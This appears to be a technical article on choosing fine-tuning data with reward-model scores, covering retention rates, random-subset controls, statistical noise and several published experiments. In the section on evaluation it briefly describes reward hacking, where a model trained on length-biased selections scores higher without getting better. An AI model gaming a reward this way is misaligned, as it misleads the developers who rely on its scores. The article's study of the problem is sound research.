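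If the developer keeps every response that scores above 3, about 5% of this pool remains. About 97% of these are middling responses whose scores were raised by error, and average quality rises by only 0.34 standard deviations. The correlation between score and quality is 0.52, and the formula would give a gain of 1.06 for that correlation, so two reward models with the same correlation can differ threefold in how much they improve quality. As the cut-off rises further, average quality approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but their assumptions lead to 1.) A developer who wants to keep a small share of the pool therefore needs to know how accurate the scores are near the top.

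### When a smaller set beats a larger one

Higher average quality does not guarantee a better model, because a smaller set also contains less information. An estimation problem makes the trade-off easy to see. Suppose the aim is to estimate a single number by averaging examples. Each example is off by a bias B, which all the examples share, and by a random deviation of its own with variance v. The expected squared error of an average over K examples is

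$$B^2 + \frac{v}{K}$$

More examples shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. Write B_N for the bias of the full pool of N examples and B_K for the bias of the selected K. If selection leaves v unchanged, the smaller set gives the better estimate when

$$B_N^2 - B_K^2 > v\left(\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The left side is the squared bias that selection removes, and the right side is the price of having fewer examples.

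With v = 1, keeping K = 1,000 of N = 10,000 examples raises the variance by 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. Suppose the pool has a bias of 0.05. Selection that cuts the bias to 0.03 lowers the squared bias by 0.0025 − 0.0009 = 0.0016, which is more than the added variance. Selection that cuts it only to 0.045 lowers the squared bias by about 0.0005, so the developer would do better to keep the whole pool. Selection breaks even when it cuts the bias to 0.04. Even if selection removed the bias completely, the developer would have to keep at least 385 examples to beat the full pool.

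A random subset keeps the pool's bias and has more variance, so in this model it always does worse than the full pool. A top-K set beats a random set of the same size whenever its bias is smaller. A top-K set can therefore beat that random set and still do worse than the full, unfiltered pool.

The increase in variance from discarding examples also depends on the size of the pool. Keeping a tenth of 100 examples adds 0.09 to the variance, far more than the entire squared bias of 0.0025. Keeping a tenth of a million adds only 0.000009, which a cut in bias from 0.05 to 0.0499 is enough to offset.

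Combining this with the selection-gain formula gives a best retention rate for each pool size. The table below takes ρ = 0.5 and assumes, purely for illustration, that each standard deviation of quality gained lowers the bias by 0.03 from its starting value of 0.05. The entries are squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| Retention rate | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
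| 100% | 3.50 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| 50% | **3.45** | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| 30% | 4.40 | **1.40** | 1.10 |
| 10% | 10.56 | 1.56 | **0.66** |
| 1% | 100.10 | 10.10 | 1.10 |

With 1,000 candidates, filtering hardly helps. With 10,000 the best of these rates is 30%, and with 100,000 it is 10%.

None of these numbers would carry over to a language model. Fine-tuning teaches many things at once, so the bias differs for each kind of prompt, and a selection that reduces one bias may increase another. If the reward model has a systematic error, selection can also add a bias that the pool didn't have. The value of data also doesn't follow 1/K exactly, because most of the model's learning has already happened in pretraining, and eight answers to one prompt teach it less than answers to eight different prompts. But shared flaws in the data don't average out in a language model either, so the general pattern that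 a larger pool allows a stricter filter should still hold.

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues analyze a more realistic case, in which an imperfect scorer selects training examples by difficulty and correctness. They derive exact test error curves for selection rules that use an example's label and for rules that ignore it. The curves show that a small selected set can beat the full one under some conditions but not others, with a sharp boundary that depends on the amount and quality of the data.

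Dohmatob and colleagues confirmed the predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also use the theory to explain why researchers working on mathematical reasoning have given contradictory advice. Some have found that more data is always better, while the developers of LIMO and s1 got excellent results from small, heavily filtered sets. The boundary may well be different for chatbots, because a prompt can have many good answers, while a photograph usually has one right label.

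### Experiments with different retention rates

The clearest case of a smaller set outperforming a larger one comes from agents that operate a web browser. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *WebSTAR*, had an OpenAI agent attempt each of 1,326 tasks on live websites 16 times, and kept the 13,338 attempts that a judging model considered successful. Another judging model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then graded every step in those attempts from 0 to 10. Fewer than half of the steps were correct, even though the attempts had succeeded.

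He and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all 97,000 steps from a set of successful attempts and another on only the 46,000 correct ones. The second model still saw the other steps as context but didn't learn to reproduce them. The average success rate on ten websites was 29.9% with all the steps and 39.6% with only the correct ones. Models trained on correct steps kept improving as the dataset grew, while those trained on all steps levelled off early, as one would expect if the bad steps act as a bias.

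A stricter filter did not help further. In another experiment, He and colleagues varied the grade that a step needed and always trained on 100,000 steps, so only quality changed and not quantity. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion parameters completed tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, in one attempt and in at least one of four:

| Cut-off grade | One attempt | Four attempts |
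|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 4 makes a large difference. Beyond 5 there is no clear improvement, although the selection-gain formula predicts one. The simplest explanation is that a higher grade may not make an already correct step a better example. Stricter cut-offs also require the agent to make many more attempts to produce 100,000 qualifying steps.

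The grades were also fairly rough. He and colleagues rated 100 steps by hand and found 52 good. o4-mini passed 47 of the steps, including 36 of the good ones. Filtering raised the share of good steps from 52% to about 77%, but discarded 16 of the 52 good ones. Grades that differ from human ratings this often on a simple good-or-bad decision probably can't separate a 6 from an 8 very reliably.

For mathematics, the best result came from an intermediate amount of filtering. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, began with about 2.3 million solutions written by a strong model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. To find the ones most likely to be right, they had GPT-4o-mini solve each problem twice and kept a solution only if all three final answers agreed, which left 800,000. They also made a mixture of 1.6 million, consisting of those 800,000, a whole public collection of maths problems and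 some of their synthetic problems. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 2.3 million solutions | 63.59 |
| Mixture of 1.6 million | 64.19 |
| 800,000 with agreeing answers | 63.55 |
| Mixture plus 500,000 low-quality examples | 62.95 |

The differences between the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance, though the mixture also beat the full set by 0.9 points on a 72-billion-parameter model. Training on the 800,000 alone, roughly a third of the data, did about as well as training on everything. The filter probably also removed many hard problems, which may be why filtering did no better.

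The low-quality examples had very long prompts or came from adding constraints to existing problems, which sometimes made the problems unsolvable. Including these examples enlarged the dataset by almost a third and lowered the score by 1.2 points. All models trained for a single pass, so those given larger sets trained for longer and still did worse. None of these filters used a reward model, so the experiment shows the effect of removing bad data, not how well a reward model would identify it.

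Discarding too much of the pool can also hurt performance. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues generated two responses to each instruction, had a judging model and small programs score them against a checklist, and trained on the pairs with DPO. They kept the pairs whose scores differed most, measuring the difference either by overall checklist score or by the largest gap on any one item. The two measures gave almost the same results when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, but performance fell sharply on both benchmarks when they discarded 90%.

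Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that some pairs with similar responses are worth keeping because they are harder to tell apart. Another possible explanation for the result is that the model trained too little. Their dataset had about 130,000 instructions, and their standard settings were two passes in batches of 1,024 pairs. If they used the same settings here, discarding 40% of the pairs would leave about 150 updates to the model's weights, and discarding 90% would leave only about 25. A large gap between two scores also doesn't mean either response is especially good, so the result doesn't apply directly to top-K selection.

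With small datasets, discarding even examples known to be wrong can make the trained model worse. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judging model to compare two responses by writing out its reasoning and then a verdict. Its training data came from another model, whose verdicts sometimes contradicted the human label. Such examples are usually discarded, but Zhang and colleagues report that keeping them all worked better than aggressive filtering, although they give no figures.

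Only 9,000 examples went into this stage, so each discarded example was a relatively large loss of data. The reasoning in an example can also be useful even when its final verdict is wrong, and some of the human labels may have been wrong themselves. Zhang and colleagues followed up with reinforcement learning on correct verdicts, which could correct some of what the model learned from bad examples. A developer who doesn't add a second stage like this might need the filter more.

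### Training compute and repetition

The number of examples a model processes in training depends on the computing budget as well as the size of the dataset. With a budget of 10,000 examples, a model can go through a pool of 10,000 once or through the best tenth of it ten times. The best tenth has higher quality, but the model learns less from an example with each repetition and eventually starts to memorise the wording.

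To see how this changes the best retention rate, suppose that an average example from the pool is worth 1 unit of learning the first time the model trains on it. An example from the top half is worth 1.2 and one from the top tenth 1.5. Every repetition is worth half as much as the one before. These values are invented, and halving is probably too harsh, but they show how the ranking can flip for a pool of 10,000:

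| Examples processed in training | Top 10% | Top 50% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **1,500** | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,906 | **6,000** | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,997 | 9,000 | **10,000** |

With a small training budget, the model trains on only a small part of the pool, so the developer loses nothing by discarding the worst 90%. The model uses up the top tenth early if the budget is large, and new examples of average quality then help more than the tenth repetition of a good one.

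In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal and colleagues made this argument for text and images collected from the web. They criticised earlier filters for ranking the data and setting a cut-off without considering how much compute the training run would use. They instead estimated the usefulness of each quality level separately, then used those estimates to predict how well a model trained on a mixture of levels would do. A developer can then choose the cut-off with the highest predicted accuracy for the planned amount of compute.

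Goyal and colleagues studied large web datasets, where long training runs use up the good data. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes only a few passes over its data. *AceMath* used one pass and *WebSTAR* used two. Heavy repetition is therefore less of a problem in fine-tuning, unless a developer keeps a very small set and adds passes to compensate.

With synthetic data, a developer can also raise quality without shrinking the training set by generating more candidates. A training set of 1,000 examples could be selected from 10,000 candidates or from 100,000. With ρ = 0.5, the larger pool raises the average quality of the selected set from 0.88 to 1.33 standard deviations above the pool's average. But generating and scoring the candidates costs ten times as much, and the examples now come from the top 1% of the ranking, where the reward model's errors do the most damage.

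## Testing a selected subset against a random one and the full pool

Calculations like these can suggest how much of the pool to keep, but they assume that the scores track quality, which is often the thing a developer doesn't know. The direct way to find out is to train models on different subsets of one candidate pool and compare them. A fair test has five steps:

1. Generate and score the candidate pool once, then leave the responses and scores fixed.
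2. Choose K, and take the top-K set, the bottom-K set (the K lowest-scored examples) and one or more random-K sets.
3. Fine-tune the same starting model separately on each set and on the full pool, with the same settings.
4. Test all the resulting models, and the starting model, on prompts that aren't in the pool.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) lists the starting model among the key baselines that papers on data selection often lack. If no training set improves on the starting model, as in the small fine-tuning test in *Poolwise*, the comparison between sets means little.

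### What each comparison isolates

Comparing top-K with random-K tests the ranking, and comparing random-K with the full pool tests quantity. Comparing top-K with the full pool mixes the two effects:

$$\text{top-K} - \text{full} = (\text{top-K} - \text{random-K}) + (\text{random-K} - \text{full})$$

Suppose a model reaches 62% accuracy when trained on the full pool, 57% on the random set and 61% on the top-K set. A developer who trained only on the top-K set and the full pool would see a one-point loss and might give up on the reward model. But using less data lowered accuracy by five points, and selecting that data by rank recovered four of them, so keeping more of the ranked pool could well beat using all of it.

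The top-K and random-K sets also have to differ enough for the test to work. On average, the share of the random-K set that also belongs to the top-K set equals the retention rate. An overlap of 12.5% hardly matters, but at 80%, even an excellent reward model would make little visible difference.

Training on the bottom-K set tests whether the scores contain any information about quality. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the selection-gain formula, the bottom-K set's average quality is as far below the pool's average as the top-K set's is above it. If accuracy changes in proportion to quality, the gap between top and bottom is twice the gap between top and random, and detecting it takes about a quarter as many training runs. But a poor result for the bottom-K set is only weak evidence for the reward model, because the lowest-scored responses may be empty, truncated or in the wrong language,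 and a much simpler filter would catch those.

### The four runs in Lambert's code

The code that accompanies Lambert's book includes a test of this kind on GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths. It has four configurations:

| | Chosen by reward | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | top_per_prompt | random_per_prompt |
| K responses from the whole pool | top_k_overall | random_k_overall |

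All four select from the same stored responses, and the final test checks whether a model's answer exactly matches the answer key. Lambert's rule is to compare each reward-selected run with the random run in the same row. If the reward-selected run doesn't score higher, either the reward model or the sampled responses aren't providing a useful signal on those problems.

Sets compared across rows would differ in their prompts as well as in how responses were ranked. For example, with 1,000 prompts, eight responses to each and K = 1,000, a random draw from the whole pool misses any given prompt with a probability of about (7/8)⁸, or 34%, so random_k_overall would lack about 340 of the prompts that top_per_prompt covers.

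Prompts can also differ between sets in the pooled row, because pooled selection can favour easy ones, as Lambert warns in his lecture. A fifth run would separate the effect of prompt choice from the effect of response choice. For each prompt, the developer would randomly draw as many responses as the top-K set contains for it. This control has the same prompts as the top-K set, so comparing the two tests only the choice of responses. Comparing the control with an ordinary random-K set tests the choice of prompts.

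A failure under Lambert's rule could come from the reward model or from the responses. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, a better ranking can't do much. On GSM8K, the developer can check this by training on K correct responses selected with the answer key. If that set doesn't beat a random one either, the pool probably offers too little to choose from.

Lambert also suggests varying the number of responses per prompt and repeating the runs with a smaller model, which helps to show whether selection makes up for weak answers or merely picks among good ones. His chapter doesn't give results for any of these runs. In the lecture he says that there has been no fully open reproduction of rejection sampling, and guesses that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

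### What to hold equal or report

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) keeps the fine-tuning settings, subset size and evaluation identical, as is usual, so that the methods differ only in the examples they select. Keeping these identical is simple for top-K and random-K sets but harder for the full pool.

With 32 examples per training step, one pass over 1,000 examples takes about 31 steps and one pass over 8,000 takes 250. If every model gets one pass, the full-pool model therefore trains for eight times as many steps. Stopping it after 31 steps would make it another random-K run, because it would have trained on only 1,000 random examples. It makes sense to give the full-pool model its whole pass and report the number of steps. If the developer has a fixed computing budget, it is also useful to train a model on the top-K set for eight passes, which matches the number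 of steps but repeats the examples.

Sets with equal numbers of examples can also contain different amounts of text. If the top-K responses average 300 tokens and the random ones 200, the top-K model trains on 50% more tokens. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), which selects parts of examples, matches the total number of tokens kept across its methods as closely as possible. For whole responses, a developer can add a length-matched control by drawing a random response of similar length for each top-K response. If the top-K set beats the ordinary random set but not the length-matched one, length probably explains the gain. Longer answers may be better training data, but a developer can select them without a reward model.

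A developer testing several retention rates should draw a new random set at each rate, because results from random sets also improve as the sets grow. *Task--Specificity Score* (2026) does this and keeps the scoring model and procedure fixed. For each set, the developer should report the number of distinct prompts and their mix of topics and difficulty. The random draw and the training run should use separate seeds, and both seeds should vary, since a single random subset can be unusually good or bad.

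### Why the reward model can't judge the result

Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, as in the blue-sky example. The top-K model learns to write long answers, and the same reward model then scores them highly. The top-K model would therefore get the highest score in this test even if its answers had not improved.

Liu and colleagues criticise top-K selection for relying too heavily on the reward model, which leads to reward hacking, where a model scores higher without getting better. Evaluating with the same reward model would hide this problem. A second reward model trained on the same preference data may share the bias, and so may a judging model that favours long answers. Answer keys, unit tests and ratings by people who don't know which model wrote each answer are safer. If a judging model is the only practical option, the developer should at least report the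 length of each model's answers.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the random-K model answers 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly and the top-K model answers 61%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. The standard error of one model's accuracy, which is the typical size of its chance deviation, is then

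$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1319}} \approx 0.0135$$

or 1.35 points. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or about 1.9 points. A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors, here 3.7 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. So one run of each model can't detect a one-point gain. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 37,700 questions.

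Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a question that both get right or both get wrong contributes nothing to the difference. If the models disagree on a share d of n questions, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n). Independent models with 60% accuracy would disagree on 48% of questions, but real models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model. For models with 60% accuracy on GSM8K, that is a standard error of 1.35 points, which corresponds to disagreement on about 24% of questions.

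Some of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers, which the developer can reduce by sampling several answers to each question and averaging. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the sampling of answers. The last two rows below assume that it contributes exactly half as much on GSM8K:

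| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Paired, one answer | 1.35 | 2.6 |
| Paired, eight answers | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| Paired, unlimited answers | 0.60 | 1.2 |

Even unlimited answers per question would not make a one-point gain significant, so the developer would need more questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute, because making the answers less random this way changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would remove into noise that remains after averaging.

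### Repeating the training

Each of these figures compares two trained models, but the developer wants to know whether top-K selection would win again in a new training run, and retraining can change the result a lot. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training sets to try to fix this. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been trying to explain was smaller than that 7.7-point range.

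To detect a difference Δ 90% of the time, their formula requires about

$$2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs for each set, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Theirs was 4.4 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 on one language-understanding task, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of AI agents that fine-tune language models, most were between one and three points, though one reached 6.9. The formula gives:

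| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per set for a 1-point gap | Runs per set for a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 21 | 3 |
| 2 points | 84 | 10 |
| 4.4 points | 407 | 46 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because three runs give only a rough idea of σ. As Wang points out, more seeds also don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, since every run is scored on the same ones. For most developers, a one-point advantage for top-K selection is therefore too small to establish on a single benchmark. Publishing every run as well as the average helps. In the Greek experiment, for example, an average of 73.8 would conceal that two runs were nearly identical and one collapsed.

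### A random control that changed a conclusion

In a study posted on LessWrong in 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits from a chatbot by deleting the training examples most responsible for them. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples, scored each example for its likely contribution to a habit, deleted the highest-scored ones and retrained. One habit was presenting both sides of every question. This habit weakened as they deleted more of the examples that a judging model had picked out, but deleting equal numbers of random examples weakened it just as much. For most habits, no scoring method clearly beat random deletion. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

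Another test used a mixture in which the cause of the misalignment was known, with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. After training on everything, the model gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, which estimates an example's influence from gradients, lowered this to 12.15%. Random deletion lowered it to 13.94%, so the ranking accounts for only 1.8 points of the 6.6-point fall. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that 1.8-point difference is about 1.7. Deleting the examples selected by a judging model lowered the rate to zero, so a good scorer can beat the random control by a wide margin.

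### Reading the results

In the table below, "better" and "worse" mean a difference larger than the noise. "Equal" means the test was precise enough to rule out any difference the developer would care about.

| Result | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K better than random-K and the full pool | The ranking helps by more than the lost data costs | Use the top-K set and try nearby retention rates |
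| Top-K better than random-K, equal to the full pool | The ranking makes up for the lost data | Use the top-K set if it saves more in training than scoring costs |
| Top-K better than random-K, worse than the full pool | The ranking helps, but the set is too small | Keep more of the pool or generate more candidates |
| Top-K equal to random-K, bottom-K worse | The reward model recognises bad responses but can't pick out the best | Discard only the lowest-scored examples |
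| Top-K, random-K and bottom-K all equal | The scores carry no useful signal, or the responses are too alike | Train on a set chosen with external quality labels; if it beats random-K, replace the reward model, and if not, change the pool |
| Top-K worse than random-K | The scores favour a harmful feature, or the top-K set lacks variety | Compare lengths and prompts, then run the matched controls |
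| Random-K better than the full pool | The full-pool model trained for too long or with unsuitable settings | Check the number of steps and the learning rate |
| No set better than the starting model | The pool or the training recipe is at fault | Fix that before testing selection again |
| Differences too uncertain to call | The test is too small | Add questions and seeds, or compare top-K with bottom-K |

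## What the comparisons with random selection have found

Published comparisons with random selection usually cover only part of this test. Some use a reward model but compare selected and random sets of different sizes. Others use sets of equal size and several random draws but rank the examples by something other than a reward model. The results are mixed, and in several cases selecting by rank did worse than selecting at random.

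### Equal-sized sets of text

The most direct comparison for text is in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025). The company Atla trained Selene Mini, a judging model with 8 billion parameters, on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. A typical example contains a prompt and one or two responses, and the model learns to write a critique and a verdict.

Atla used ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the *Poolwise* test, to score four of its largest datasets. It chose these four because it expected their quality to vary a lot. For each dataset, it trained on a reward-filtered subset and on a random subset of the same size (for example, 20,000 examples each), then compared accuracy on held-out pairs and correlation with held-out ratings. Filtering was highly effective on some datasets and made less difference on others.

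The selection-gain formula predicts this kind of variation, because the gain is proportional to the spread of quality in the pool. The variation may also arise because judging models need bad responses in their training data, and a filter that keeps high-scored responses could remove them.

ArmoRM also scored the data before Atla generated the critiques, so its scores don't measure the quality of the critiques that Selene Mini learned to write. A separate check removed the 0.8% of chosen critiques that contradicted their own verdict.

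Because the subsets were equal in size, this is evidence that selecting data by reward model ranking can work better than selecting it at random. The size of the benefit is less certain. Atla used these single-dataset runs to set each cut-off and to decide which filtered datasets to keep, so the gains on the datasets it kept are probably partly due to luck. The comparison also leaves out the full datasets, so it doesn't show whether filtering worked better than training on all the data.

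### The top 100 images

In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested selection on Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model. They had a language model rewrite each of 10,000 prompts several times, then generated images from both the original and the rewritten prompts. They scored the images with three reward models. HPS v2.1 and PickScore predict human preferences, and AES predicts how attractive an image is.

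Sun and colleagues kept a prompt's images only if an image from a rewritten prompt beat the one from the original prompt on all three scores. This left 2,312 samples, which they ranked by a weighted sum of the three scores. They then fine-tuned on four different sets:

| Training set | Samples | Steps | HPS v2.1 | AES | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,312 | 1,000 | 32.20 | 6.08 | 0.987 |
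| Lowest-scored | 500 | 500 | 31.86 | 5.94 | 1.040 |
| Random | 500 | 500 | 33.10 | 6.07 | 1.110 |
| Highest-scored | 100 | 200 | 33.23 | 6.13 | 1.138 |

The top 100 did best on every measure, but the top and random sets differ in size and training time as well as in ranking. If the batch size was 128, as in the main experiments, the top-100 model would have trained on each sample about 256 times and the random-500 model about 128 times. A fair control would be a model trained on 100 random samples for 200 steps.

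HPS v2.1 and AES also helped to select the images, so ImageReward is the only independent measure in the table. The top 100 lead by just 0.028 on ImageReward. In the paper's main results, a model trained on 100 samples for 200 steps scores between 1.25 and 1.31 on three sets of test prompts, compared with 1.138 here, so details of the set-up apparently change this score by much more than 0.028.

The cleanest comparison is between the random 500 and the lowest-scored 500, which had the same number of samples and steps. The lowest-scored set did worse on all three measures, by 0.070 on ImageReward, so weaker images do seem to get lower combined scores. Part of the difference may come from the training method, which also weights each sample by how its score compares with the scores of other images for the same prompt. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do this.

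The full set's poor result probably has little to do with selection. A random 500 of its 2,312 samples has the same expected quality as the whole set, yet training on them gave better results on HPS v2.1 and ImageReward. Even the lowest-scored 500 beat the full set on ImageReward. The settings for the full run were probably unsuitable. All 2,312 samples had also already passed one reward-model filter. A random draw from everything the model generated would probably have been worse, so the experiment may understate what the reward models contribute overall.

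### Scorers that picked worse than chance

A reward model can also select worse examples than a random draw. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models without human preference labels. Each adds a small scoring layer to Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text. Most learned to score a real caption above an altered copy that, for example, described a red fence as blue.

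In one test, an image generator produced 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and each reward model picked one. An object detector then checked whether that image had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Selector | Picked images that passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.5% |
| Reward model trained on captions (2 billion parameters) | 70.0% |
| Reward models trained on images from altered prompts | 79.0% |
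| CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text | 79.5% |
| Reward model trained on images that passed or failed the check (8 billion) | 81.9% |
| Perfect choice | 95.6% |

The caption-trained model was 6.5 points worse than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.6 points worse. Its picks would make a worse fine-tuning set than one image per prompt chosen at random. Its poor transfer is not very surprising, because it had learned to compare captions of the same picture and had never trained on generated images.

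The best reward model beat random selection by 5.4 points, or about 28% of the possible gain, though the interval for that difference runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points. The model had an advantage because its training data was labelled with the same kind of check.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on captions, with 16 candidates per picture from two generators. The figures below are averages over four sets of captions and show how often the picked caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture:

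| Selector | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.1% |
| Trained on human captions against model captions | 42.3% |
| Trained on real captions against altered ones (8 billion parameters) | 39.7% |
| Trained on the generators' own correct and incorrect outputs | 32.1% |
| Perfect choice | 7.7% |

The reward model in the second row had learned to distinguish human writing from a model's writing, which is useless for choosing among candidates that were all written by a model. The examples it selected were worse than random ones on all four sets.

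The last of the reward models was clearly the best at picking captions, but it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that read images. The one trained on altered captions scored 68.2%, although its picks were no better than chance. The benchmark tests reward models on responses from other models, while selection requires them to recognise the mistakes in this particular pool. The same measure of absent objects had helped to label the training data of the model that picked best, so the captions it chose may not be better in other ways. But it kept most of its advantage on a set of pictures that Li and colleagues removed from its training data.

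### Preference training on selected and random pairs

These tests evaluate only which responses are selected. Li and colleagues also trained a captioning model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, with DPO. They made three training sets from the model's own responses to 500 prompts in each of four tasks. One set paired correct responses with incorrect ones, another paired the response a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, and the control paired two responses at random.

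| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all those mentioned | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| 3,462 correct and incorrect | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| 2,000 highest- and lowest-scored | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| 1,999 random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

Training on pairs selected by the reward model cut the share of captions with an absent object by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for random pairs. The 2.2-point difference attributable to the reward model is about one standard error with 500 captions. The captions also became 7% shorter, so they had fewer chances to mention something absent. When absent objects are counted as a share of all objects mentioned, the difference from random pairs is only 0.3 points.

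None of the three sets clearly changed accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks, and Li and colleagues conclude that they have not yet shown that the selector affects the trained model. But training hardly changed the model. The DPO loss started at about 0.69, its value when the model has learned no preference between the responses in a pair, and ended at 0.68. With so little change, one training set had little room to beat another, as in the small fine-tuning test in *Poolwise*. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an image generator with seven variants of preference training and related methods. Every version trained on selected images scored within two points of its random control, and none clearly differed from the starting model.

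A further experiment used top, random and bottom quarters of a pool to train reward models. Li and colleagues ranked real captions by CLIP, trained a reward model on each quarter, and tested the results on two benchmarks:

| Captions kept | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| Random quarter | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| Bottom quarter | 67.8% | 68.2% |

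The random quarter did best on both, but the differences could be due to chance. CLIP is not a reward model, and it was at a disadvantage here because it reads only 77 tokens and the captions averaged 150 words.

### Response quality and learning value

These rankings are all meant to find good examples. An example can also be valuable because it teaches the student, the model being trained, something it can't yet do. A reward model can help measure this too if it scores the student's own answer to the same question, which shows how much the student still has to learn, rather than the training response, which shows the quality of the text the student will learn to reproduce.

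Take three questions with made-up scores:

| Question | Student's answer | Training response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

If there is room for only one example, top-K selection picks question 1, which has the best response but would teach the student very little. Selecting by the student's lowest score picks question 3, which the student answers badly but which also has a bad training response. Question 2 is the most useful, and selecting by the largest difference between the two scores picks it. Using the difference also cancels any prompt offset.

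Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, selected existing questions, called seeds, by their learning value. In each round, the student answered the seeds, and a scoring method selected 1,000 of them. A stronger teacher model then wrote a new question and answer based on each selected seed. The researchers added the new examples to those from earlier rounds and retrained the student from its original weights.

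The experiments covered four tasks, each with a different student model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), the easier levels of the MATH dataset, logic puzzles, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The control used randomly chosen seeds.

The best method overall selected the seeds on which the student had the highest loss on its own answer, meaning that the student gave low probabilities to the words it was writing. This method didn't use a reward model. Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more training data to match the best method on each task.

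Kessler and colleagues also selected the seeds where a Skywork reward model gave the student's answer the lowest scores. On the logic puzzles, this worked slightly better than selecting by loss, but on the Game of 24 it did worse than random selection. The reward model gives longer answers higher scores, so a low score on the Game of 24 could mean only that the answer was short. The game was probably also unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

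On GSM8K, selecting the seeds with the highest-scored student answers worked less well than selecting those with the lowest-scored answers. Applying ordinary top-K selection to a student's own answers would mean choosing the questions the student already handles best.

Choosing the questions that the student got wrong, according to an answer key, worked as well as the loss-based method on the MATH problems and the Game of 24, but much worse than random selection on GSM8K. A wrong answer shows that the student has something to learn, but one more example may not be enough to teach it.

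The closest Kessler and colleagues came to selecting by the difference in reward-model scores was to have a judging model grade the teacher's and student's answers together, then select the seeds it classed as hard. This was also somewhat effective, though less so than selecting by the student's loss, and it took far more compute because the teacher had to answer and grade every seed.

The experiment helps show which questions to generate more data from, but not which finished examples to keep. The teacher's new questions resembled the selected seeds only loosely. A seed's score correlated only weakly with the score of the new example generated from it, although sets of hard seeds tended to produce hard sets of new examples. Kessler and colleagues also used the reward model to score the seeds' reference answers, which comes closer to measuring response quality. They report in one passage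 that this did worse than scoring the student's answers, but in another that the two performed equally well.

### When sampling by score is nearly random

Kessler and colleagues also replaced the strict ranking with softmax sampling, which draws each seed with a probability proportional to e^s, where s is its score. The resulting models did worse, and the selected seeds had almost the same distribution of scores as a random draw.

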